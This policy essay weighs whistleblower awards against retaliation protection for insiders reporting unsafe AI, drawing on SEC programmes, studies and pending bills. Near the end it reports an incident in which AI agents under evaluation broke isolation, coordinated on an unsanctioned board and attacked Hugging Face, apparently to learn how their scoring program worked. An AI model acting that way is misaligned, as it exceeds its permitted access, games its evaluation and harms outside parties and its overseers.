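# Paying for reports of unsafe AI: conflicts of interest in whistleblower awards and bounties

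## Who gets paid, and where a conflict of interest can arise

Reward-funded detection is any arrangement that pays the people who find violations according to what they find. Its best-known form is the whistleblower award, which an authority pays to an informant whose information led to a sanction. A bounty, by contrast, is a payment offered in advance to anyone who reports a defined fault or violation. Inspectors, auditors and whole agencies work under the same kind of arrangement when their fees or budgets rise with the violations they find. Lawmakers use such payments because insiders often learn of a violation well before any authority does and usually have reasons to keep quiet. The usual objection is that paying people according to what they find may bias their findings.

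Suppose an engineer at an AI company knows that it skipped a safety test that the law required, and she stands to receive between 10 and 30 percent of any fine. If the fine were $20 million, she would receive $2 million to $6 million, provided that an authority agreed that the law required the test, that the company skipped it, and that her report brought the matter to light. Whoever decides each of these points could also have a personal stake in the outcome.

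A person has a conflict of interest when others rely on their judgement and they have a personal stake that could distort it. By this definition, the engineer has one even if she reports exactly what she saw, because readers can't tell how much the $6 million influenced her report. That uncertainty is a reason to check the report but a poor reason to dismiss it, since someone who wants money can still be telling the truth.

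### Five roles

Paying one participant by results can do something quite different from paying another, so it helps to keep five roles apart.

A person who is paid by results for finding and reporting violations has a reason to describe an ambiguous event as a clear breach, and to look for breaches that carry fines. But she cannot convict anyone herself. Other people have to judge her claims, and her conflict of interest does limited damage as long as they have none of their own.

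Investigators decide which reports to follow and what evidence to gather. If their bonuses or their agency's budget grow with the fines, they have reason to prefer rich companies and easily proven violations, and to stop looking once they have enough to convict. This is a greater concern in hard cases, where the facts that would clear the company take effort to find. Congress guarded against this conflict in the award programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets. Under the U.S. Code, employees of regulatory agencies, the Justice Department and law enforcement organisations cannot receive the programme's awards, and neither can some auditors who learn of a violation during a required audit.

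The adjudicator decides whether a violation occurred. An adjudicator who earns more for finding a violation than for finding none has a direct reason to find violations that did not occur. Only an appeal can correct these false positives.

The person who decides whether a reporter qualifies and how much she gets often has an interest in paying less, because if unspent award money stays with the agency, every refusal saves it money. Congress seems to have foreseen this, since the SEC is not allowed to consider the balance of its award fund when it sets an amount. Another conflict arises when the prosecutor also sets the award, because the reporter may end up as a witness for the side that controls her pay.

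The money for awards and bounties may come from a treasury, a pool of past fines, an insurer or the developer itself. A fund that depends on fines needs new ones to keep going. A developer that pays bounties for reports about its own systems has an interest in those reports being few, narrow in scope and kept out of public view.

One agency can hold several of these roles. The SEC investigates, brings the case and sets the award. The office that runs the award programme is part of the SEC's Division of Enforcement (SEC, 2024). This concentrates a good deal of discretion in one agency, but its staff receive no share of the sanctions.

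### Four distortions

Across the five roles, payment by results can distort the work in four ways.

The obvious risk is a false or exaggerated report. Suppose the company ran only part of the test, on an earlier version of the model, and the engineer reports that it skipped the test. With $6 million at stake, she could misinterpret an ambiguous fact in good faith. The SEC requires informants to sign their tips under penalty of perjury and can permanently bar those who submit materially false statements, according to its *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). Such rules deter lying but do much less to prevent honest mistakes influenced by the prospect of an award.

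Awards can also lead people to neglect problems that earn no award, which is harder to detect because there is no bad report to examine. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a company that releases a model even though internal testing shows that, once a user gets around its safeguards, it gives extremely effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If no law forbids the release, there is no violation and no fine, so a sanction-share award (one set as a percentage of the fine) would pay nothing. The institute uses the example to show a gap in California's general law against retaliation, but sanction-share awards have the same gap.

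The third distortion is delay. If a violation that continues for another six months draws a larger fine, the engineer has a reason to wait before reporting it. She also has a reason to hurry, since the SEC pays only for information it does not already have and a colleague may file first. Whether she waits probably depends on how many people know. She would be foolish to wait if a team of thirty knew, but she risks little by waiting if she alone saw the test log. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, but this helps only if somebody can establish when the informant first knew. Investigators can also delay, by leaving a small case open in the hope that it becomes a large one.

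The last conflict arises because the engineer can settle privately with the company, taking money to stay silent instead of reporting to the authority. If nobody else knows and her report would certainly bring the $20 million fine, any secret payment between $6 million, the most she could earn by reporting, and $20 million leaves both of them better off. In general, the range of such payments has width (1 − s)F, where F is the fine and s is the reporter's share. If the report has only some chance of succeeding, both ends of the range shrink in proportion, but there is still room for a deal. A second employee who knows does more to prevent one, because the company then has to pay two people to stay silent.

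Regulators have dealt with milder versions of this bargain. An SEC rule prohibits impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible violation, including through a confidentiality agreement. In fiscal year 2024 the SEC brought a record 11 actions under the rule, according to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*, and it settled with seven public companies over agreements in which employees waived whistleblower rights. Enforcement has since slackened, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026).

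An unpaid reporter may also have a personal stake. An engineer who holds stock in her company loses money if her report lowers the share price, while a colleague who wants her manager's job may gain from the same report. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between signing broad nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms and giving up vested equity. OpenAI apologised and promised to remove the terms from future contracts, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Those employees already had a financial reason to stay silent. An award would have given them a financial reason to report, and it is not obvious that the two together would bias a person more than the first alone. How much awards change what people report is a separate, empirical question.

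### How the SEC pays an informant

Congress created the SEC programme in 2010, and later proposals have used it as a template. If the engineer's company told investors it had run the missing test, securities law would apply, and the procedure would be as follows.

1. The engineer files a tip on the SEC's own form. She can stay anonymous if a lawyer files for her. The tip must contain original information, meaning information from her own knowledge or analysis that the SEC did not already have. She may tell her employer first, and if she goes to the SEC within 120 days of doing so, the SEC counts the earlier date as the date of her report.
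2. Staff in the SEC's Office of Market Intelligence read the tip and decide whether it deserves an investigator's time. Names, examples of particular transactions and non-public documents all improve its chances. The SEC investigates in confidence and generally will not tell her whether it has opened a case.
3. If the SEC brings an action and obtains monetary sanctions of more than $1 million, it posts a notice on its website. The notice does not mean that any tip led to the case or that anyone will receive an award, as the SEC's *Claim an Award* page warns.
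4. She has 90 days to claim. Her information must have caused the SEC to open or reopen an investigation or follow a new line of inquiry, or must have contributed significantly to an investigation already under way. Staff propose an answer, she can contest it, and the commissioners decide.
5. If she succeeds, the SEC pays her between 10 and 30 percent of the money it has collected, which may be less than the sum it imposed. Where several informants qualify, they share that percentage.

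The Commission considers how significant the information was and how much the claimant helped, and it can pay less to someone who took part in the violation. For awards of $5 million or less, it presumes that the claimant should receive the full 30 percent unless something counts against them. A claimant can appeal a refusal to a federal court, but can't appeal the amount if it falls within the statutory range.

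An informant receives nothing if the sanction is exactly $1 million, but if it is one dollar more and fully collected, the award is at least $100,000, and about $300,000 under the presumption. An informant whose case is near the threshold therefore has an unusually strong reason to make it look slightly bigger.

The SEC pays awards from a fund that Congress created for them. The fund takes in sanctions that the SEC has not distributed to victims, but the SEC deposits no newly collected sanctions while the balance exceeds $300 million. If the fund cannot cover an award, the SEC takes the shortfall from the sanctions collected in the same case. The fund also finances some work of the SEC's inspector general, but it does not finance the enforcement staff, so they cannot protect their own budget by filling it. In fiscal 2026 the SEC received about 26,000 tips and awarded more than $158 million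 to 65 people, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results*. These figures suggest that most informants will receive nothing, though they do not give a success rate, because an award can come years after the tip.

### Programmes that could already reach an AI developer

Other American programmes can also reach an AI company indirectly, when a safety failure comes with fraud or another offence that qualifies for an award. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery, in what is called a qui tam suit. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) identifies "AI washing", or overstating what a product's AI does, as conduct that might fall under the Act. The Act would most naturally apply in the engineer's case if the developer had sold its model to a federal agency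 and falsely certified that it had run the test.

The Justice Department runs several award programmes. Its Criminal Division began a three-year pilot in August 2024. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Criminal Division Updates (Part 2)*, the pilot pays up to 30 percent of the first $100 million in net proceeds that an offender forfeits, and a smaller percentage above that, with no guaranteed minimum. In May 2025 the division made procurement fraud and corporate sanctions offences eligible too, as NAVEX's *Analyzing The U.S. Department Of Justice's New Whistleblower Rewards Programs* (2025) reports. The Antitrust Division's programme is much narrower, because the division has no power of its own to pay informants and relies on the Postal Service's. Mondaq's *An Unusual Partnership* explains that a report must therefore concern a violation affecting the Postal Service.

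The newest programme is the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program (WHIP), which pays $10,000 to $30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges. The National Fraud Enforcement Division announced it nineteen days after Assistant Attorney General Colin McDonald told its leaders, in a directive of 1 October 2026, to design incentives for whistleblowers. The Treasury is committing $25 million to the programme, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Fraud Division Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program*.

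Because WHIP payments are small and fall within a fixed range, informants have much less reason to inflate a fine or wait for it to grow, although they can still seek larger awards elsewhere. The timing is harder to defend, because informants may be paid before any court has ruled on the accusation. National Law Review's *The Whistleblower Windfall* stresses that payment can follow as soon as prosecutors file and unseal charges. The department that decides whether to charge also decides, at its sole discretion, whether to pay.

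| Programme | Pays after | Could cover at an AI developer | Would not cover | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC awards | Sanctions above $1 million, once collected | False statements to investors about safety tests | A skipped test that involved no breach of securities law | SEC |
| False Claims Act | A recovery for the government | False certification of a test under a federal contract | A lapse with no false claim on government money | Legal 500 |
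| Criminal Division pilot | A forfeiture above $1 million | Procurement fraud, sanctions offences | A safety failure without a listed crime | Mondaq, NAVEX |
| WHIP | Criminal charges | Health-care fraud, or fraud on programmes of eight agencies, including the Department of War | Breaches that are not crimes; unsafe products sold without fraud | National Law Review |
| Antitrust Division programme | A criminal fine or recovery of at least $1 million | Price fixing or bid rigging that affects the Postal Service | Safety failures as such | NAVEX, Mondaq |

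No US federal, California or EU law now in force appears to pay for AI safety reports as such. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, instead protects certain employees of large AI companies from retaliation when they report specific and substantial dangers arising from catastrophic risk, or violations of the law's disclosure rules. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an anonymous channel for reports under the EU's AI Act. Protection against retaliation for these reports is due to begin on 2 August 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) describes both schemes and mentions no award in either.

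The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still pending in Congress on 5 November 2026, would also protect informants without paying them. Congress had not yet settled what the engineer's company would be required to do, either. Later that month, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still listed mandatory federal safety rules for the most advanced models among the bills under discussion.

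The closest thing to an AI-specific award scheme is the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which covers hardware. It would give informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected for export-control violations, and its award fund would come from such fines. The Senate has passed the bill but the House had not yet voted, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach three chip measures to the annual defence bill, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* does not list this bill among the three. Even if it becomes law, it would pay for reports of smuggled chips, so the engineer who reports a missing safety test would not qualify for an award.

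## Deciding whether to pay insiders who report

A legislature that wants insiders to report unsafe AI must forbid companies from punishing them, and it can also pay them when a report succeeds. If protection works perfectly, an engineer who reports a missing safety test keeps her job or recovers what she lost when the company dismissed her, so she ends up roughly where she started. An award would leave her better off than if she had said nothing, which creates a conflict of interest. Accepting that conflict makes sense only if awards bring in reports that protection alone would not, and those reports are about as reliable as the others.

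### What awards do to reporting

One way to look for an effect is to compare industries where reporting pays with industries where it usually doesn't. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They began with 2,171 shareholder class actions and removed suits against smaller or foreign companies, suits that judges had dismissed, and suits that settled for less than $3 million, which are often frivolous. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud. This was sometimes not the person the press called the whistleblower. In the Enron case, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins.

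"Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?" found that employees revealed 17 percent of the frauds it studied, compared with 10 percent for auditors and 7 percent for the SEC. In healthcare, employees revealed 41 percent, compared with 14 percent in all other industries. The paper attributes this difference to money. Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the government, so an employee who finds fraud there can more often bring a qui tam suit under the False Claims Act and keep 15 to 30 percent of the recovery. The successful qui tam informants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. The difference persisted after controlling for other industry characteristics.

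Healthcare may still be unusual in ways that the controls missed. Perhaps more employees see a hospital's bills to the government than see a manufacturer's accounts. The percentages also include only frauds that came to light, so if journalists and analysts watched healthcare less closely, employees would account for a larger share there even if no more of them came forward. Because all of these cases settled before a verdict, they can't show whether informants who hoped for money were right more often than those who did not.

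*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) came closer to isolating the effect of money. It examined more than 5,000 qui tam suits filed between 1994 and 2012, during which three appeals-court rulings made such suits more lucrative for informants. Each ruling bound only the lower courts in its own region, so the study could compare the change in those courts with the change over the same period in courts that the ruling did not reach (difference-in-differences). Appeals courts assign cases to randomly selected judges, which makes it unlikely that the rulings simply followed local trends in fraud.

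After a ruling, the affected courts received 6.9 percent more suits, and the Justice Department spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit. The share of suits that it joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that settled rose by 3 percent. Both shares should have fallen if the extra money had mainly attracted people with nothing to report. The data also showed no fall in the proportion of whistleblowers who had first reported internally, although critics of awards predict that employees will go straight to the authorities.

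This is good evidence that more money brings in more reports. It is weaker evidence about their quality, because the rulings changed more than the informants' incentives. Some gave informants more power to negotiate settlements, which alone could have produced more settlements. Others increased the damages or penalties at stake, which gave the Department more reason to join a suit and companies more reason to settle a weak one. The longer investigations may mean that informants brought better information, which is the paper's interpretation, or that their claims were harder to check.

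An authority that pays for reports has to be able to tell good ones from poor ones, because the number of poor suits may have grown even if average quality improved. If the Department had joined 25 of every 100 suits before a ruling, the study's figures would imply about 107 suits afterwards, of which the Department would join 27 or 28. The number it did not join would rise from 75 to about 79.

There are two further reasons to be cautious about applying these results to AI. The rulings increased awards that already existed, so the results do not show what happens when an authority first starts paying. The suits also concerned fraud against the government, where invoices and payment records can often settle what happened. Whether a developer tested a model adequately is more open to interpretation, so an informant hoping for an award could more easily be wrong.

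Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) studied what regulators gain from insiders' help in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, which compared American enforcement actions with and without a whistleblower. Whistleblower involvement was associated with higher penalties for companies and employees, longer prison sentences for executives and a quicker start to proceedings. The draft version covered 1,133 firms that faced action between 1978 and 2012, and 145 of these cases involved at least one whistleblower complaint, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. According to JD Supra's summary of the draft, the additional penalties came to more than $16 billion, but cases with a whistleblower took ten months longer. Both findings on timing may be right, since a regulator with an inside source could start sooner and then have more to investigate.

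These results do not show that awards work. According to Compliance Week's *Study*, penalties were 30 percent higher and prison sentences nearly twice as long when insiders helped, even before the SEC began offering large awards. If anything, this supports protecting insiders without paying them, because it suggests that they were useful to regulators without the prospect of an SEC award. The insiders also may not have caused the higher penalties. The analysis controlled for the number and type of violations, but employees may be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would have drawn heavy penalties anyway.

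### Moral motives and money

If most insiders report for moral reasons, paying them may be unnecessary. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looks at what moved people to report in 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, a Washington organisation that works with whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. Beri and Baker usually spent 90 to 180 minutes on each, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing and what followed. Where the record was unclear, they give a range, counting every unclear case as a no for the lower end and as a yes for the upper end.

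At least 87 percent of these whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, 27 percent had a financial one, and at least 33 percent bore a grudge. Many had more than one motive. Money may have been the only motive in just one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation for reporting, and at least 13 percent received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57 percent, but it helped the careers of 17 to 30 percent.

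Only four of the 30 people reported through a process that could have paid them, so few could have had an award in mind. The 87 percent therefore does not show that awards are unnecessary. The 27 percent includes people who hoped to gain from their own employer, such as an auditor who could expect some benefit from uncovering wrongdoing. Only five people, or 17 percent, had a financial motive from outside the organisation.

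The choice of cases matters even more, because everyone in the sample reported, succeeded and became well known. An award would have to persuade people who know of wrongdoing and keep quiet, and they don't appear on lists of notable whistleblowers. The moral motives of those who reported anyway are a poor guide to what would persuade them. Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem and tried to reduce it by noting what they could find about silent colleagues. They also compared several accounts of each case, because whistleblowers have an interest in appearing altruistic. This makes the 87 percent more credible, though press interviews are still not a good way to find out who wanted money.

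Although moral motives are prominent among whistleblowers, Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office pay them 10 to 30 percent of the sanction, or more if sanctions are too low to provide enough incentive. They base this mainly on economic theory, experiments and the SEC's record.

People who stand to be paid also give moral reasons for reporting. Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, studied 26 informants who had brought qui tam suits and were entitled to a share of any recovery. Their top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism, as Beri and Baker report, and half of them described stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Many felt that the money did not match what they had sacrificed, according to Bankhead (2010). Someone who has received a large award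 may prefer to remember acting from principle, but these accounts do not support the idea that paid informants must be indifferent to the wrongs they report.

One objection is that pay crowds out moral motives. An engineer who would have reported out of duty may hesitate once reporting looks like a way to get rich, particularly if her colleagues will assume she did it for the money. According to Beri and Baker, Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments found that rewards make people more likely to report, but it found conflicting evidence on crowding out.

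The two findings are compatible. Suppose that 100 engineers each know of a violation and that 10 of them would report it unpaid. If an award puts off two of the 10 and persuades five of the other 90, the number of reports rises to 13, even though crowding out has occurred. The 6.9 percent increase that Dey and colleagues found is also a net figure. It shows that more people sued, whatever effect the larger awards had on moral motives. But the rulings only enlarged existing awards, so the study would have missed people whom the idea of payment had already put off.

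An engineer who objects to the money could also leave it unclaimed, since the SEC pays only those who apply. That may satisfy her conscience, but it would do less to stop her colleagues from guessing at her motives. Crowding out seems a weak reason to rule out awards, though it does seem worth watching for when an authority introduces them.

### Equity and the price of silence

At a leading AI company, money already plays a part in the decision whether to report, even before anyone offers an award. This weakens the crowding-out objection, which is easiest to believe if money plays no part until then. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), cites self-reported data on engineers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Their median total pay is about $557,000 a year,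 of which 44 to 57 percent, or $245,000 to $317,000, is in shares or similar rights.

Such equity is usually hard to sell. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that employees often have to wait for a sale organised by the company. A company that controls the sale can pressure an employee without dismissing her, and can keep doing so after she leaves.

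OpenAI used this kind of pressure in its former exit agreements. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The company backed down after press coverage, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. Anyone who had serious concerns but signed would be much harder to find than Kokotajlo, so here too we can't tell much from the known cases about how many people money has kept quiet.

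*Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes a complaint that OpenAI employees filed under securities law in July 2024. The employees alleged that the company had made staff waive the compensation Congress intended for whistleblowers, and had required them to get its consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The case was unresolved as of June 2025. If the allegations are correct, an employee could lose equity by speaking and had signed away the award that might have made up for the loss.

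The complaint relied on the SEC rule against impeding informants. A company can violate that rule by imposing a silencing agreement, even if the agreement never silences anyone. The employees also argued that OpenAI had misled investors by breaking its public safety commitments. Wilson and colleagues observe that this argument would not protect employees of a company that had never made such commitments, however dangerous its models were.

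Findings about the cost of reporting are also hard to apply to AI engineers because their pay is so high. Dey and colleagues followed up to 1,168 informants and estimated that their long-term income fell by about 8.6 percent, or $6,500 a year. The expected award was about $140,000, roughly three years' salary for a rank-and-file employee, and the researchers conclude that awards help compensate informants for their losses. For the median Anthropic engineer, however, $140,000 is about three months' total pay. Dey and colleagues also estimated each informant's income from the median in the informant's neighbourhood, which would miss lost shares unless the informant moved. An AI engineer could lose far more than the average informant in the study, though this doesn't show how large an award she would need.

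### The case for protection alone

Supporters of protection would deal with the equity problem by forbidding the company to take the shares. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, argue that such laws place almost no burden on developers. A company only has to refrain from punishing employees who lawfully disclose information to the government. It does not have to run a test, file a report or delay a product.

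Protection can also cover reports of dangers that no law forbids, such as the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. An employee who reported such a release would get no sanction-share award, but a protection law could cover her as long as she reasonably believed that the danger was serious.

Protecting insiders also involves money, but the payment depends on retaliation rather than on the violation they report. Ganz and Koch recommend compensation for lost equity, double back pay and civil penalties paid to the victim. The engineer would receive this money for how the company treated her, whether or not it had skipped the safety test. She might therefore be tempted to describe an ordinary dismissal as retaliation, but she would have much less reason to exaggerate what she saw in the test log.

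A badly chosen threshold can give employees a reason to exaggerate. California's SB 53 protects reports of danger only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. The catastrophe must also arise in one of the ways the law lists. An employee who has found a lesser hazard may be tempted to call it catastrophic so that the law will protect her. Ganz and Koch would prefer to protect reports of any reasonably believed danger to public health and safety, whatever its cause.

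Their guide also recommends protecting people regardless of motive, because employers often use mixed motives to defeat valid claims. This is sensible, since many whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample bore grudges, and a resentful engineer may still have an accurate test log. The guide doesn't recommend for or against awards.

Money may also leave some of people's reasons for keeping quiet in place. In at least 40 percent of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower had doubted that anyone would act on the report. Ganz and Koch call this doubt the primary deterrent to whistleblowing. They recommend deadlines like those in the EU's whistleblowing directive, under which the authority must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. The directive does not require member states to pay awards.

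There is less evidence that protection increases reporting. Ganz and Koch write that whistleblower protections reveal 40 percent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. But the share of fraud that whistleblowers reveal does not show how many of them would have kept quiet without legal protection. Dyck and colleagues compared frauds from before and after the changes that followed the Enron and WorldCom scandals, which included new protection for employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They found no evidence that the protection had an effect, although the share of frauds revealed by auditors rose from 6 to 24 percent over the same period. Their sample ends in 2004, so they might have missed a small or slow effect.

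Protection against retaliation is hard to use, partly because an employee usually has to suffer retaliation first and then show why it happened. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Milder retaliation is even harder to prove. One AI employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

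Legal remedies can also be slow. The US Labor Department took nearly four years to investigate the retaliation complaint of John Barnett, who had reported safety problems at Boeing, and another three years passed before he gave a deposition. Few engineers could comfortably wait that long for back pay.

Retaliation seems common among people who do come forward. Of the 17 employees in Dyck and colleagues' sample whose names became public, 82 percent said that they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. In the much larger set of False Claims Act suits, Dey and colleagues found that more than a third of employee informants reported being fired and that only 21 percent had suffered no retaliation. These figures rely on the employees' own accounts, and people who suffered retaliation may be more likely to sue.

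### What Congress is considering

Congress has so far concentrated on protecting insiders who report. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (U.S. Congress, 2025). The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a violation of federal AI law, a security vulnerability, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. Federal employees have had protection under the same standard for decades.

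An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the Department failed to act, she could sue in federal court. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. She would have six years to file a claim, according to Legal 500.

Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an announcement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which fails if any senator objects, but the bill was still pending in November.

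Lawmakers were still working on the defence bill at the start of December. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not passed before it meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The protection bill has sponsors from both parties, so it may fare better than most in the new Congress.

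California's protections may also depend on Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would have replaced state safety laws for the most advanced models with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan has since been reworking the bill to override only less strict state laws. The new version could leave California's stricter provisions in place.

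Congress could reasonably protect whistleblowers first and add awards as it creates duties that an authority can enforce with fines. Protection would be useful even before such duties exist. If the law required the engineer's company to run the safety test, an award might persuade her to report when the promise of keeping her job would not. Evidence from the False Claims Act gives some reason to expect that reports like hers would be no worse on average. Beri and Baker add a tactical reason to go slowly, since companies might argue against audits by pointing to a very generous whistleblower programme.

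If Congress later adds awards through a separate law, that law would need its own ban on waivers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would prevent employees from signing away the rights and remedies it creates, but those do not include an award. Without a new ban, a company could ask a departing engineer to give up any future award in return for keeping her shares.

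## Defining which reports and which people qualify

A sanction-share award can only follow a sanction, so whoever writes the list of violations also decides which reports can earn money. Many dangers that an AI engineer might notice break no law. Even when a law applies, the authority often responds without a fine. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces American export controls, issued 455 warning letters in fiscal 2025 but completed only 53 administrative enforcement actions, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. Those actions produced about $108 million in civil penalties. Most of that seems to come from a single $95 million penalty against the software company Cadence Design Systems, which would leave an average of about $250,000 for each of the other 52. Under a scheme that paid 10 to 30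 percent, an informant whose report led to a warning letter would have earned nothing, and one whose report led to an average smaller case would have earned between $25,000 and $75,000.

A legislature could make payment depend on some other event, such as a breach of a developer's published safety framework, a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, or a model behaviour that the authority can reproduce. Someone would still have to decide whether the event occurred, and the more that decision depends on opinion, the more an award can influence what people claim.

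### One early warning under four rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July.

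Suppose something similar is about to happen at a developer. On 20 June, three weeks before the break-in, an employee reading a test log finds a few dozen messages between agents about the scoring program. She sends the log to an authority.

If the award requires a proven violation, a regulator or a court decides whether the informant earns it. Both sides can argue from a written rule, and the loser can usually appeal, so this trigger leaves the least room for bias, though it still leaves some. According to *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties without evidence that a company knew about the violation. An informant's award can therefore depend on what officials infer a manager knew, even when nobody disputes where the chips went.

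The employee would probably get nothing for her June report, because exchanging messages between agents inside a developer's own systems violates no obvious law. The main federal computer-crime statute applies to people who intentionally gain access without authorisation. A violation might follow in July, but by then the victim would also know about the break-in. She could still earn an award if the authority ignored her warning, the break-in happened and her log later helped to prove a case, but that award would depend on her warning having failed to prevent the break-in.

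Her report could qualify sooner if awards covered breaches of the developer's published framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it, so a breach there is already a violation of law. Elsewhere, a legislature would have to make the framework enforceable. A regulator or court would then have to interpret a document that the developer wrote. The log would show whether the developer had broken a promise that agents under test could not communicate with one another. But if the framework promised only "appropriate safeguards", each side would hire experts to argue over whether the safeguards were appropriate.

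Paying for reports of breaches would also give developers a reason to make vaguer promises in their frameworks. It works best where a law sets the framework's minimum content and the developer cannot quietly remove promises it finds hard to keep.

The Institute for Law & AI recommends protecting AI whistleblowers who believe in good faith that they are reporting a "substantial and specific" danger. It models this standard on an Illinois law that covers all employees in the state and on the federal law for civil servants, both of which consider what the employee believed. That is reasonable for protection, because an engineer should not lose her job over an honest mistake. But it would be a poor condition for payment, since a sincere false alarm would earn as much as an accurate warning, and the prospect of money would make it easier for employees to believe there is a danger.

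If payment requires the danger to have been real, someone has to estimate how likely a harm was before it happened. In June, a panel of experts might reasonably have disagreed about whether the agents' interest in the scoring program was a serious threat or a nuisance for the people running the test. In August, few would have called it a nuisance. But if the developer had acted on the report and prevented the break-in, the panel might have decided that the employee exaggerated. The panel would need to judge the report on what was knowable on 20 June, which is hard for anyone who knows what happened next.

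An easier test, borrowed from the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would be whether the company failed to respond appropriately to a specific danger. Records can show when managers received a warning and what they did about it. Someone would still have to decide what response was appropriate, but with less guesswork. However, an employee who gains an award only if her managers fail to respond has a reason to write a warning they will overlook. Requiring her to send it in writing to a named officer would give her much less opportunity to do so.

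To check whether a reported behaviour can be reproduced, the authority's technicians run the same model in the same conditions and see whether the agents do it again. This requires no judgement about the law or the future, but the technicians do have to decide how closely to copy the conditions and how many times to try. If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour that appears in 1 percent of runs, this probability is about 40 percent after 50 runs and 95 percent after 300. Whoever chooses the number of runs can therefore strongly influence the result, so the rule should fix that number before testing begins.

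The employee's report would be unusually hard to reproduce. Ten agents might never do what 1,200 did, and a full-scale repeat would probably need the developer's computers and cooperation. Reproducing the behaviour would also show only that a model can behave that way, not that anyone was careless or that the behaviour would cause harm. An authority could deal with this by publishing a list of behaviours that qualify. The drafters would have to use judgement, but they would do so before any particular claimant had money at stake.

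Large awards seem safest when they depend on a proven violation. Congress could bring the June report within that rule by requiring developers to investigate written safety warnings and record what they did. The authority could then fine a developer that ignored a warning, even if no break-in followed. Narrower payments for listed behaviours could depend instead on whether the behaviour can be reproduced. A good-faith belief in danger would remain a reason to protect someone, but not to pay her.

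### The chips bill as a model

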